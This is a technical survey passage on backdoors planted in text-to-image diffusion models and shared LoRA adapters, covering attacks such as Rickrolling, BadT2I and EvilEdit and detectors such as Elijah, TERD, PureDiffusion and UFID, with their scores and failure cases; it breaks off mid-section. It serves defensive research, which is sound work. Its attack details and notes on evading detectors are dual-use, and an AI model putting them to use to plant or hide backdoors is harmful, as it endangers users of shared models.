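# Trigger inversion and input probing for backdoored text-to-image models and their adapters

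## Backdoors in text-to-image models and how detectors are tested

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. A backdoor in such a model is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted by training the model or editing its weights, and that only a particular feature of the input, called the trigger, activates. The model draws what the prompt describes unless the trigger is present, in which case it produces the attacker's target, such as the same photograph every time or a cat in every scene that should contain a dog. Someone who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger, but can look for the backdoor in two main ways. Trigger inversion means trying to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the suspect model behave as a backdoored one would. Input probing means feeding the model chosen inputs and checking whether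 it responds abnormally.

The problem exists because most people download these models from sharing sites such as Hugging Face instead of training their own. Many also download adapters, small files that add a style or a character to a model they already have. Planting a single backdoor can take less than two minutes, as Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) showed in *Rickrolling the Artist* by tampering with one component of Stable Diffusion, the openly released model family used in much of this research.

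### From prompt to image

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. A tokenizer lower-cases the prompt, splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to a fixed length. The text encoder, a network named CLIP, then turns the tokens into vectors that depend on context. In "a dog under an umbrella", for example, the vector for "dog" also reflects the words around it. $C(y)$ denotes the matrix whose columns are the vectors of prompt $y$.

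The image begins as an array of random Gaussian noise. The array is smaller than the finished picture because the model works in a compressed "latent" space. At each step, a denoising network takes the array, the step number and $C(y)$, and predicts which part of the array is noise. The sampling procedure then removes some of that noise. Rombach and colleagues give examples that use between 25 and 1,000 steps. After the last step, a separate decoder converts the array to pixels.

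Rendering means running this whole process once, and it is slow. Most models run the denoiser twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and amplify the difference so that the image follows the prompt more closely. At 50 steps, one image takes 100 passes through a large network. A detector that has to inspect images must repeat these passes for each one.

Training works backwards from finished pictures. The trainer takes the latent array $z_0$ of a captioned image, picks a step $t$ at random and mixes in Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

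$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so $z_t$ runs from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, has to recover the noise, and the loss is its average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,C(y)\big)\big\rVert_2^2\Big]$$

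*Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (Truong, Dang and Le, 2024) derives this loss from a bound on the likelihood of the training images. The derivation gives each step its own weight, but practitioners drop the weights because the model produces better images without them. The denoiser's output depends on both the noisy array and the prompt, so an attacker can hide a trigger in either.

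The prompt steers the picture through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Let $F_t$ hold the intermediate image features at step $t$, one column per location in the picture. Each layer computes queries from the image, and keys and values from the prompt:

$$Q=W_Q F_t,\qquad K=W_K\,C(y),\qquad V=W_V\,C(y)$$

The layer then forms the weights $A=\mathrm{softmax}(Q^\top K/\sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the length of a key vector. Each row of $A$ belongs to one location in the picture and sums to 1 over the tokens. The layer's output at that location is the average of the value vectors, weighted by that row. Roughly, the keys determine where in the picture a token has influence, and the values determine what it contributes there. The column for "dog", laid out as a picture, is the attention map of "dog". Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters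 for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* that keys and values are computed directly from the prompt's vectors. The queries change as the image forms, but anyone who has the model's weights can compute the keys and values for any prompt without generating an image.

### Triggers, altered parts and targets

*BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) states the attacker's aim as two conditions on a model $f$. For a clean prompt $x$, the image $f(x)$ matches the meaning of $x$. For a prompt $x^*$ that contains the trigger, the image $f(x^*)$ shows the behaviour the attacker chose. A backdoor must meet both conditions, since the first user of a model that draws cats for every prompt will notice that it is broken.

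The earliest attacks on diffusion models put the trigger in the starting noise and used generators that take no prompt. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) presents an attack named BadDiffusion. In its example, a generator of celebrity faces produces one particular picture of a cat when a pattern shaped like eyeglasses is added to the starting noise, whatever the rest of the noise is. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) either blends a whole image, such as Hello Kitty, into the noise or puts a small patch in one corner of it. The target can be a single picture or a class of pictures, including a class that the generator's normal training data does not contain. When the target is a class, the triggered outputs differ from one another, which removes the most obvious sign of tampering. Noise triggers are limited in practice because somebody has to control the starting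 noise, and a person typing into a website usually does not.

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) covers both kinds of input. Its noise triggers work on prompt-free generators with many different sampling procedures. For Stable Diffusion, the trigger is a word added to the caption, and the target is again a fixed image. The nonsense word "mignneko" worked well. Triggers that barely changed the caption's vectors worked badly, because the model then produced the target about as often without the trigger as with it. The text encoder was frozen, so the denoiser received almost the same input in both cases. A text trigger therefore has to noticeably change at least part of $C(y)$, unless the attacker also tampers with the encoder.

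The Rickrolling attack of Struppek and colleagues modifies only the text encoder. Its trigger can be a single character, such as a Cyrillic o, which looks the same as the Latin letter but has a different character code. When a prompt contains the trigger, the altered encoder produces the vectors of a hidden prompt, so a request for boats on a lake yields an image of the singer Rick Astley. A milder version leaves most of the prompt unchanged and adds one attribute, such as a style. Inspecting only the denoiser's weights will not reveal the attack, because it leaves them unchanged.

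BadT2I puts the backdoor in the denoiser and leaves the text encoder clean. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes three possible targets for the attack: adding a patch of chosen pixels to the picture, replacing one object with another, or changing the style.

EvilEdit changes even less of the model. It edits only the cross-attention weights, linking a trigger to a target object. In *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) timed it at under 17 seconds, with no training images. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another attack on cross-attention, triggered by the prompt's meaning. If the wording can vary, there may be no single trigger token for a search to find.

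Personalization attacks exploit tools that teach a model a specific object, such as a user's own dog or backpack, from a few photographs. Textual Inversion stores the object as the vector of a new token and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, while DreamBooth retrains the denoiser. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack...*, supplied photographs that did not match the words, so that the phrase "beautiful car" produced one particular Chow Chow. With Textual Inversion, prompts that lack the phrase are unaffected because they do not use the planted vector. With DreamBooth, the original meaning of the words competes with the planted one, and the target appears only some of the time.

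A learned vector can also carry its own backdoor. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship*, made a shareable pseudo-word for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower. It works normally in most prompts, but when combined with "on fire" it produces a preset, unrelated picture. They intended the backdoor to protect against faked news photographs. A detector that flagged the file would be correct that it contains a backdoor, but this wouldn't show that the owner was malicious.

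Lin and colleagues tested five of the text attacks on the same task, replacing dogs with cats in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had the vision-language model GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about the images. In the table, "success" is the share of triggered prompts that produced a cat, and "rest kept" is the share of the prompt's other details that still appeared in the image.

| Attack | Trigger | Part altered | Target | Success | Rest kept |
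|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | pattern in the noise | denoiser | fixed image | – | – |
| TrojDiff | image or patch in the noise | denoiser | fixed image or class of images | – | – |
| VillanDiffusion | pattern in the noise, or words in the prompt | denoiser | fixed image | – | – |
| Rickrolling | character in the prompt | text encoder | hidden prompt or attribute | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| BadT2I | text in the prompt | denoiser | patch, object or style | 40.3% | 82.2% |
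| EvilEdit | text in the prompt | cross-attention | object | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| Personalization, Textual Inversion | new token | learned embedding | particular object | 88.7% | 30.3% |
| Personalization, DreamBooth | existing tokens | denoiser | particular object | 51.3% | 60.2% |

The last two columns show a trade-off between producing the target and preserving the rest of the image. Rickrolling nearly always produces its target cat but loses almost everything else in the scene, while EvilEdit keeps the image close to what the user requested but misses its target four times in ten. Success also depends on what the target has to replace. BadT2I succeeded 40.3% of the time when it had to replace a dog with a cat, but 99.6% with a patch in the corner and 91.3% with a black-and-white style, neither of which contradicts the prompt.

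### What an adapter changes

The backdoor that Chou and colleagues planted in Stable Diffusion with VillanDiffusion did not require a new copy of the model. They trained it as a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which is also the format of the style and character adapters that people share. A LoRA leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ of the base model untouched and adds a correction to it. For a layer with input vector $u$ and output $h$,

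$$h=W_0u+\Delta W\,u,\qquad \Delta W=BA$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows and as many columns as $u$ has entries, and $B$ has $r$ columns and as many rows as $h$ has entries. The number $r$ is the rank, and it is small. A layer of 768 by 768 has 589,824 weights. At rank 8 its adapter needs only $8\times(768+768)=12{,}288$ numbers, about 2% as many.

The matrix $A$ reduces every input to eight numbers before $B$ expands them again, so the update can respond to at most eight independent directions in the input. If $A$ maps an input to zero, the layer's output is the same as it would be without the adapter. An update to $W_K$ or $W_V$ changes how the denoiser uses the prompt's vectors, while an update inside the text encoder changes the vectors themselves.

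A small adapter can still be dangerous. The VillanDiffusion adapter had rank 4, or 6,144 parameters for a 768-by-768 layer, and the text encoder stayed frozen.

An adapter usually also comes with an activation word, which the uploader advertises and the user types to call up the style or character. Sharing sites often label it a "trigger word", but it is not a backdoor trigger, since the user types it on purpose and gets the advertised result. It still complicates detection, because a benign adapter also has a word that sharply changes the output.

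### Two detection questions

The operator of an image service wants to know whether an incoming prompt carries a trigger. That is input-level detection. A sharing site that is deciding whether to host a file has a different question, namely whether the model or adapter contains a backdoor at all, and it has no triggered prompt to start from. That is model-level detection. (The vocabulary is unsettled. Lin and colleagues use "model-level" for methods that remove a backdoor, which is a separate job.)

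Running an input-level detector over many prompts is not a reliable way for a sharing site to find out whether a model is backdoored, because the prompts may not contain the trigger. If the trigger is one token in a vocabulary of 50,000, a random ten-token prompt contains it about once in 5,000 tries. Even a flawless detector could therefore correctly label a thousand prompts as clean when the model is backdoored. If the trigger is an ordered pair of tokens, there are 2.5 billion candidates.

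Neither a flagged prompt nor the absence of one settles whether a model is backdoored. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm when running 100 prompts through a model with no backdoor is $1-0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. A site that rejected every model with a flagged prompt would therefore reject nearly all of them. To judge a model from its flagged prompts, the site would need to know how many false alarms a clean model normally produces, and it would still need a way to get the trigger into the prompts.

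Trigger inversion tries to find that missing input. A successful search provides evidence about the model and, unlike a bare verdict of "backdoored", gives the service operator something specific to block.

Both questions also depend on the detector's access to the model. A white-box detector uses the model's weights and internal values, such as the attention weights $A$. A black-box detector has only inputs and outputs, like a customer who pays for images from someone else's server. A sharing site holds the uploaded file, so it has white-box access to the adapter, and also to the base model if that is public.

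### Scoring a detector

To test a detector, researchers plant published attacks in a model, mix the backdoored cases with clean ones and count the mistakes. The cases are prompts in input-level detection, and models or adapters in model-level detection. Suppose a detector examines four backdoored adapters and five clean ones and gives each a suspicion score:

| | Scores |
|---|---|
| Backdoored | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 |
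| Clean | 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |

With the alarm threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four backdoored adapters, a true positive rate of 75%, and one of the five clean ones, a false positive rate of 20%. At a threshold of 0.25, it flags all four backdoored adapters but also two clean ones (40%). At 0.75, it flags no clean adapters but only two of the backdoored ones (50%). A true positive rate means little without the false positive rate, since a detector that flags every adapter has a true positive rate of 100%.

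The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold. Here there are $4\times5=20$ pairs. The backdoored scores 0.90 and 0.80 are each higher than all five clean scores, 0.60 is higher than four of them, and 0.30 is higher than three. The backdoored case therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.85, or 85%. Guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUC can still do poorly at the strict thresholds that a busy site would need, because the AUC averages over every threshold, including those that nobody would use.

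Attack success rate measures the attack, not the detector. If the attacker behind the adapter that scored 0.30 renders 50 prompts containing the trigger and the target appears in 20 of the images, the attack success rate is 40%, close to BadT2I's rate on dogs and cats. A detector can miss such a backdoor even when it tests the exact trigger, because the trigger doesn't always produce the target. One rendering has a 60% chance of looking normal, and three independent renderings all look normal about 22% of the time ($0.6^3$).

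The figure also depends on which model judges the images. For EvilEdit, Lin and colleagues report 61.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 37.1% with an ordinary image classifier on the same task. They attribute part of the difference to the classifier's fixed labels, which often do not match the target's level of detail.

Detection rates likewise depend on which attacks and base model the researchers chose to test, and those choices are often narrow. The BackdoorDM benchmark tests noise triggers on a small generator trained on CIFAR-10's 32-by-32-pixel images, and text triggers on Stable Diffusion 1.5. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Stable Diffusion model with a denoiser three times as large and a second text encoder. A detection threshold tuned on version 1.5 needs to be retested on SDXL, if only because the denoiser receives the prompt through two encoders instead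 of one.

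## Recovering triggers added to the starting noise

Researchers first developed trigger inversion for image classifiers. In 2023 they adapted it to diffusion models, beginning with triggers that are patterns added to the starting noise. Most of this work uses small generators that take no prompt.

### Why classifier methods need a label

A classifier assigns each picture a label such as "cat" or "dog". Suppose an attacker has trained one to answer "cat" whenever a small sticker appears in the picture. An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, describe how a classifier method called Neural Cleanse would look for the sticker. It takes $n$ pictures of dogs, $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and searches for one pattern that turns them all into cats:

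$$\tau_{\text{cat}}=\arg\min_{\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(\text{cat},\,f(x_i+\tau)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the loss $\ell$ is small when $f$ outputs "cat". The method then does the same for "dog", starting from pictures of cats. Some pattern will nearly always work, because one can paint a whole cat over the dog. A backdoor is suspected if one label needs a much smaller pattern than the others.

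The formula requires a target label and clean pictures to start from, and a diffusion model has neither. It turns noise into a picture, and the defender doesn't know which picture the attacker chose. The defender could try each of ten labels as the target, but can't try every possible picture.

### The shift that a noise trigger leaves behind

The way out is to look for a trace in the denoising process instead of a particular result. The BadDiffusion attack shows where the trace comes from. To teach a model the backdoor, the attacker turns the target picture into noise step by step, as in ordinary training, but also mixes in a little of the trigger $\delta$ at each step. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, split the result into three parts:

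$$x_t=\underbrace{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1}}_{\text{content shift}}+\underbrace{(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})\,\delta}_{\text{trigger shift}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon}_{\text{noise shift}}$$

The array $x_t$ replaces $z_t$ from the earlier formulas because most of these generators work directly on pixels. Each $\alpha_t$ is slightly below 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$'s up to step $t$. With $\delta=0$, this is ordinary training. By the last step, $T$, the target picture has almost vanished and $x_T$ is roughly $\epsilon+\delta$, which is random noise centred on the trigger instead of on zero.

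To generate a picture, the sampler goes the other way:

$$x_{t-1}=x_t/\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;-\;g_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\;+\;\sigma_t\,\epsilon$$

Here $g_t=(1-\alpha_t)/\sqrt{\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$ is a number set by the noise schedule, and the last term is a little fresh noise. Nothing in this formula mentions $\delta$, so if the trigger is to disappear from the picture, the denoiser's output $\epsilon_\theta$ has to contain some multiple of it, $\lambda_t\delta$. The multiple follows from requiring each sampling step to remove the amount of trigger that the corresponding training step added:

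$$g_t\,\lambda_t\,\delta=\frac{1-\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\;\delta
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\lambda_t=\frac{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The result uses the identity $1-\alpha_t=(1-\sqrt{\alpha_t})(1+\sqrt{\alpha_t})$. It is approximate because it treats the content and noise parts as if they averaged out. $\lambda_t$ depends only on the noise schedule, so it is the same for every trigger and target. A defender who doesn't know the target picture can therefore still write down an equation that the unknown trigger must satisfy.

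Truong and Le published this formula for $\lambda_t$ in *PureDiffusion* (2024). A year earlier, An and colleagues had proposed the underlying idea, arguing that a backdoored model must preserve a trigger-related shift through every denoising step. They assumed that the shift was proportional to the trigger but did not calculate the proportion.

### The first detector, in 2023

Elijah, the detector that An and colleagues built on this idea, uses only step $T$. That is the one step at which the defender knows the input in advance, since it is just noise plus the pattern. The search looks for the pattern $\tau$ that minimizes

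$$\mathrm{Loss}(\tau)=\Big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[\epsilon_\theta(\epsilon+\tau,\,T)\big]-\lambda\tau\,\Big\rVert$$

The denoiser's output averages zero on clean noise, so any consistent nonzero average comes from the pattern. The search starts with a pattern of random values between 0 and 1. It adds the current pattern to a batch of noise arrays (100 of them for 32-by-32-pixel images), passes the batch through the denoiser once, and averages the outputs. It adjusts the pattern by gradient descent to bring that average closer to $\lambda\tau$. It makes 10 or 100 such updates, depending on the type of model, and generates no images along the way.

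An and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on some of their models and chose 0.5. This worked for BadDiffusion because 0.5 is close to the value given by the later formula. On the usual schedule, $\alpha_T$ is 0.98 and $\bar\alpha_T$ is almost zero, so $\lambda_T\approx1/(1+0.99)\approx0.50$.

The search returns some pattern for any model, clean or not, so Elijah needs a second stage to reach a verdict. It adds the pattern to 16 fresh noise arrays, renders the 16 pictures and measures two things. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures:

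$$S=\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\,\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$$

A low score means the pictures are alike, as expected if the pattern triggers a fixed target. The other measure, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is high for a noisy image. It helps because a clean model was not trained on noise with a shifted centre and tends to produce poor, noisy pictures from it, whereas an attacker's target is usually a proper image.

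If the defender has examples of models backdoored by another attack, Elijah trains a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the two measures. If the defender has only clean models, Elijah sets a threshold that 5% of them would fall below and flags any suspect model that scores below it.

An and colleagues tested 151 clean models and 296 models backdoored with BadDiffusion, TrojDiff or VillanDiffusion. The random forest was at least 98% accurate for each attack. With the uniformity threshold alone, accuracy fell to 92% on BadDiffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, the set of small images used in most of these tests. The detector also caught every backdoor in a test with square triggers from 3 to 9 pixels wide.

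Elijah also tests two ways to evade its own detector. Training the model to suppress the shift at step $T$ stopped the backdoor from working, as did leaving step $T$ clean and starting the shift one step later. Both failures support the claim that the backdoor depends on the shift, but they don't show that Elijah's search will always find it. In later tests, the search often failed.

### Better ways to search

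The constant 0.5 is the obvious weak point. The attacker decides how the trigger enters the training process, and different choices give different values of $\lambda_t$. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, point out that TrojDiff trains its denoiser to output only the noise, with no trigger term, which would make the right value zero. (Truong and Le later derived a nonzero value for TrojDiff, so the two groups disagree about this.)

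TERD gets rid of the constant by comparing two noise samples. Suppose the defender has found the right pattern and feeds the denoiser two inputs that contain it, made with different noise, $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. One output should be $\epsilon_1$ plus some unknown multiple of the trigger, and the other $\epsilon_2$ plus the same multiple. After subtracting each input's own noise, the two remainders are equal, whatever the multiple was. TERD therefore minimizes the difference between them:

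$$\mathcal{L}(\tau)=\Big\lVert\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_1,\tau),t)-\epsilon_1\big]-\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t(\epsilon_2,\tau),t)-\epsilon_2\big]\Big\rVert-w\lVert\tau\rVert$$

The last term, with a small weight $w$, rewards larger patterns. Without it, the search could return all zeros, because a denoiser that predicts clean noise well leaves no remainder. Elijah's loss has the same trivial solution but no term to discourage it.

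The defender needs the target picture to build the inputs $x_t$, but does not know what it is. TERD therefore works in two stages. For the first 3,000 updates, it replaces the target with random noise and uses only the noisiest 1% of steps, where the target has almost no influence. It then generates a picture from the current pattern with a ten-step sampler and uses that picture as the target for 1,000 more updates, on both the noisiest and the cleanest 1% of steps.

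PureDiffusion keeps the constant but calculates it for many steps:

$$L(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\,\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\lambda_t\tau\big\rVert_2^2$$

The input at step $t$ now comes from running the sampler from step $T$ down to $t$ with the pattern in the starting noise. Each update backpropagates through all those passes, which takes a lot of memory. The 2024 version stops after the first 10 denoising steps, and the 2025 version stops after the first 50. Truong and Le found that these early steps carry more information about the trigger than later ones.

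The 2025 version also adds a second pass that compares two noise samples, much as TERD does. The first pass alone found patterns that produced the target 93% of the time but lay at an average distance of 29.8 from the true trigger. The second alone found patterns closer to the true trigger, at an average distance of 19.3, but they produced the target only 73% of the time. Running both in sequence gave a 93% success rate and an average distance of 18.3.

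A defender who doesn't have the coefficients for $\lambda_t$ can measure it by planting a backdoor with a known trigger $\hat\delta$ in a copy of the suspect model, running the copy, and calculating $\lambda_t=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\cdot\hat\delta\,/\,\lVert\hat\delta\rVert_2^2$. This works because $\lambda_t$ does not depend on the trigger, but it does depend on the attack method, so the defender still has to guess which method the attacker used. Truong and Le recommend the procedure for defenders who cannot see the model's weights, but planting a backdoor in a copy requires those weights.

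The search in *Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does not use the shift at all. At each update it renders a batch of pictures from noise plus the current pattern, and changes the pattern to make the pictures more alike. CLIP's image encoder converts each picture to a vector $Z_i$, and the loss is

$$\ell_s=1-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\cos(Z_i,Z_j)$$

where $n$ is the number of pictures. This needs no assumption about $\lambda_t$, but it runs into a different problem. Clean models also have patterns that make their outputs alike, usually by producing a plain colour or static. Jiang and colleagues therefore add a penalty for pictures whose entropy, roughly the variety of their pixel values, is extremely low or extremely high. Without the penalty, detection accuracy fell from 100% to 65% on BadDiffusion and from 97% to 51% on VillanDiffusion, which is little better than guessing.

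### Judging the recovered pattern

Elijah detects backdoors by checking whether the generated pictures are alike. This check can fail even when the search has found the trigger, for example when TrojDiff's target is a whole class of pictures, such as horses.

Mo and colleagues' TERD tests the recovered pattern instead of the generated pictures. Clean starting noise follows a normal distribution centred on zero, and triggered noise follows one centred on the trigger. TERD measures the difference between these distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When both have a standard deviation of 1, the divergence for the $i$-th number in the pattern is $\tau_i^2/2$. On a clean model, the search should return a pattern whose values are all close to zero.

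TERD then takes the mean and variance of these values over the whole pattern. It needs both because triggers come in different shapes. A faint image with a value of 0.3 at every pixel has a divergence of 0.045 everywhere, which raises the mean but leaves the variance at zero. A patch that covers a tenth of the image with a value of 1 has almost the same mean, 0.05, but a variance of 0.0225. A defender who has only clean models can flag any suspect that scores more than three standard deviations above the clean models' average on either measure.

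A service operator can also use the recovered pattern to detect triggered inputs. TERD tests whether a given noise array $\epsilon$ is more probable under the clean distribution or the triggered one. When the two distributions have equal spread, it flags the array if $\tau\cdot\epsilon>\lVert\tau\rVert^2/2$. Mo and colleagues report no errors on 50,000 noise samples.

Jiang and colleagues still judge the pictures, but look for a large group of similar ones instead of averaging similarity over every pair. Diff-Cleanse flags a model if at least half of the pictures fall in a group with a similarity above 0.9. For attacks whose target is a class, they lowered that cutoff to 0.75. A real defender would not know which cutoff to use, because the attacker keeps the kind of target secret.

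PureDiffusion's 2025 version uses both kinds of test and flags a model if either is positive. The picture test is positive if adding the pattern makes the pictures at least five times more alike, measured by the average distance between them. The pattern test is the same as TERD's. When Truong and Le planted backdoors with three different targets, the picture test detected 52% of the models and the pattern test 97%. When they kept the trigger faint enough to resemble ordinary noise, the picture test detected 97% and the pattern test 24%. Using both tests together detected at least 97% in each case.

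The false positive rates they report for the same experiment are harder to believe. With three targets, the picture test wrongly flagged 6.8% of clean models, but the combined test flagged only 1.1%. The combined test flags a model when either test is positive, so it can't produce fewer false alarms than the picture test alone, and the two figures cannot both come from the same runs and thresholds.

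### Detection rates and hard cases

The 2024 papers reported results at least as good as those originally reported for Elijah, and much worse results for Elijah itself. Mo and colleagues tested 100 clean and 120 backdoored CIFAR-10 models and reported that TERD classified every one correctly. A detector tuned on those small models also made no errors on models that generate celebrity faces at up to 256 by 256 pixels. In the same comparison, Elijah's random forest put every model in the TrojDiff test, clean or backdoored, in the same class.

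Jiang and colleagues tested 177 clean and 196 backdoored models. Diff-Cleanse correctly classified models as clean or backdoored 97% to 100% of the time, and the patterns it recovered produced the target in 71% to 100% of renderings. Elijah still did well on BadDiffusion but was right only 50% to 62% of the time on two groups of VillanDiffusion models.

Mo and colleagues also measured how close the recovered patterns came to the true triggers. The table gives the average distances on CIFAR-10.

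| Attack | Elijah | TERD |
|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| TrojDiff | 22.6 | 4.3 |
| VillanDiffusion | 43.0 | 30.0 |

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so a distance of 20.7 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.37 per number, compared with a standard deviation of 1 for the starting noise. Apart from TERD's result on TrojDiff, the recovered triggers are at best rough approximations of the real ones.

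A recovered pattern can produce the backdoor's target without closely matching the real trigger. An and colleagues had noticed that this was usually true of their patterns. In 2024, Truong and Le compared PureDiffusion with Elijah on ten pairs of triggers and targets, and PureDiffusion's pattern was closer to the real trigger in nine. For a stop sign 14 pixels wide, its distance from the trigger was 38.8, barely less than Elijah's 39.7. Yet it produced the target in 87.5% of renderings, as often as the real trigger did, compared with 50% for Elijah's pattern. Distance is therefore a poor guide to whether a pattern proves that a backdoor exists. It matters more to an operator who wants to block the trigger the attacker will really use.

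Truong and Le published the most demanding comparison in 2025, using 100 clean and 200 backdoored models. They tested the attacks' default triggers, such as a grey box, and others they had found harder to recover, including warning signs and a stop sign 18 pixels wide. Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

| Attack | Triggers | Elijah | TERD | PureDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
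| BadDiffusion | default | 89% / 53% | 96% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadDiffusion | difficult | 25% / 50% | 12% / 0% | 93% / 0% |
| TrojDiff | default | 43% / 13% | 93% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| TrojDiff | difficult | 16% / 17% | 65% / 0% | 98% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | default | 12% / 40% | 89% / 4% | 100% / 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | difficult | 8% / 32% | 6% / 14% | 76% / 4% |

TERD's perfect score in 2024 depended heavily on the choice of triggers. On difficult triggers, it missed 88% of the BadDiffusion models and 94% of the VillanDiffusion models. Elijah did worse than guessing in several rows of the results, flagging a larger share of the clean models than of the backdoored ones. PureDiffusion performed much better, and on the difficult triggers, the patterns it recovered were closer to the real ones, at average distances of 6.7 to 17.7, compared with 15.6 to 28.5 for TERD.

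PureDiffusion's figures come from its designers. Elijah's and TERD's first figures also came from their designers, and they fell sharply when a rival group chose the triggers. Truong and Le say they don't know why some triggers are harder to recover than others. Trigger size seems to matter. With the 18-pixel stop sign as the trigger and a hat as the target, the patterns recovered by Elijah and TERD never produced the hat on one type of model, while PureDiffusion's did 69% of the time. All three detectors also recover triggers less well when the attacker has poisoned only about 10% of the training data, although PureDiffusion's results decline the least.

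TERD began to miss backdoors when Mo and colleagues reduced TrojDiff's trigger to a tenth of its strength. Weakening the trigger this much also visibly degrades the model's normal pictures, because clean and triggered noise then overlap heavily. *Noise in Diffusion Models Is a Learnable Input* (2026) notes that a strong TrojDiff trigger, which leaves little room for random noise, can show up as artifacts in the generated images. *BadRSSD* (2026) presents an attack that uses no fixed pattern and reports that TERD fails against it.

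### Why the method does not carry over to words

All four detectors exclude text triggers. Mo and colleagues justify this by saying that a defender can easily stop text attacks by cleaning the text encoder or having people inspect the prompts. But cleaning the encoder doesn't help against BadT2I or EvilEdit, which leave it untouched, and people can only spot triggers that look out of place. *BadBlocks* (2025) notes that text triggers have their own defences and that attacks on adapters remain underexplored.

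These searches rely on a shift in the starting noise that text attacks don't produce. A noise trigger moves the centre of that noise, and the sampler has to remove a known amount of the shift at each step. Truong and Le point out that text attackers generally poison the training data without changing the diffusion process. The starting noise then stays centred on zero, and the denoiser's output contains no fixed multiple of the trigger to solve for.

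Looking for similar pictures doesn't transfer easily to text-to-image models either. A clean generator without prompts has little reason to draw the same thing from every noise sample, so a pattern that makes it do so is suspicious. In a text-to-image model, ordinary words such as "Eiffel Tower" are supposed to make the pictures alike.

The search also depends on the form of the trigger. For a 32-by-32 generator, a noise trigger is always an array of 3,072 numbers, and gradient descent can adjust each one slightly to reduce the loss. The defender doesn't need to know a patch's location or size, because the search can leave the values outside the patch near zero.

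Words are discrete, so no token lies halfway between "cat" and "umbrella". A search can adjust a token's vector continuously, but it usually ends at a vector that matches no real token, and the nearest real token may not set off the backdoor. The defender also doesn't know how many tokens the trigger has or where in the prompt it must appear. Each additional token multiplies the number of candidates by the size of the vocabulary.

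## Testing whether images stay alike when the prompt changes

A trigger word is hard to search for, but the operator of an image service only needs to know whether an incoming prompt contains one. One way to check is to change the prompt slightly and generate the image again. If the image hardly changes, a trigger may be controlling it.

This test works on a black-box model because it uses only prompts and images. The UFID detector uses it to check whether whole images stay alike, while the BlackMirror detector uses it to check whether one wrong detail keeps appearing.

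### Appending phrases and comparing the pictures

*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector for both noise triggers and text triggers. For a noise input, the detector adds fresh Gaussian noise with a weight of 0.01 and generates the image again. Words can't be changed slightly by adding noise, so for a text-to-image model it appends a random phrase to the prompt, drawn from a pool of unrelated phrases such as "Iron Man" and "Kitchen Dish Washer".

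By default, UFID makes four variations of each prompt and renders them. CLIP's image encoder turns each picture into a vector $Z_i$, and UFID computes the cosine similarity of every pair of vectors. It then combines the similarities into a single score called the graph density. The name comes from treating the pictures as points in a network and the similarities as the strengths of the links between them:

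$$D=\frac{\sum_{m<n}\cos(Z_m,Z_n)}{M(M-1)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of pictures. If $D$ is above a threshold, UFID blocks the prompt. Otherwise the user receives the picture made from the original wording.

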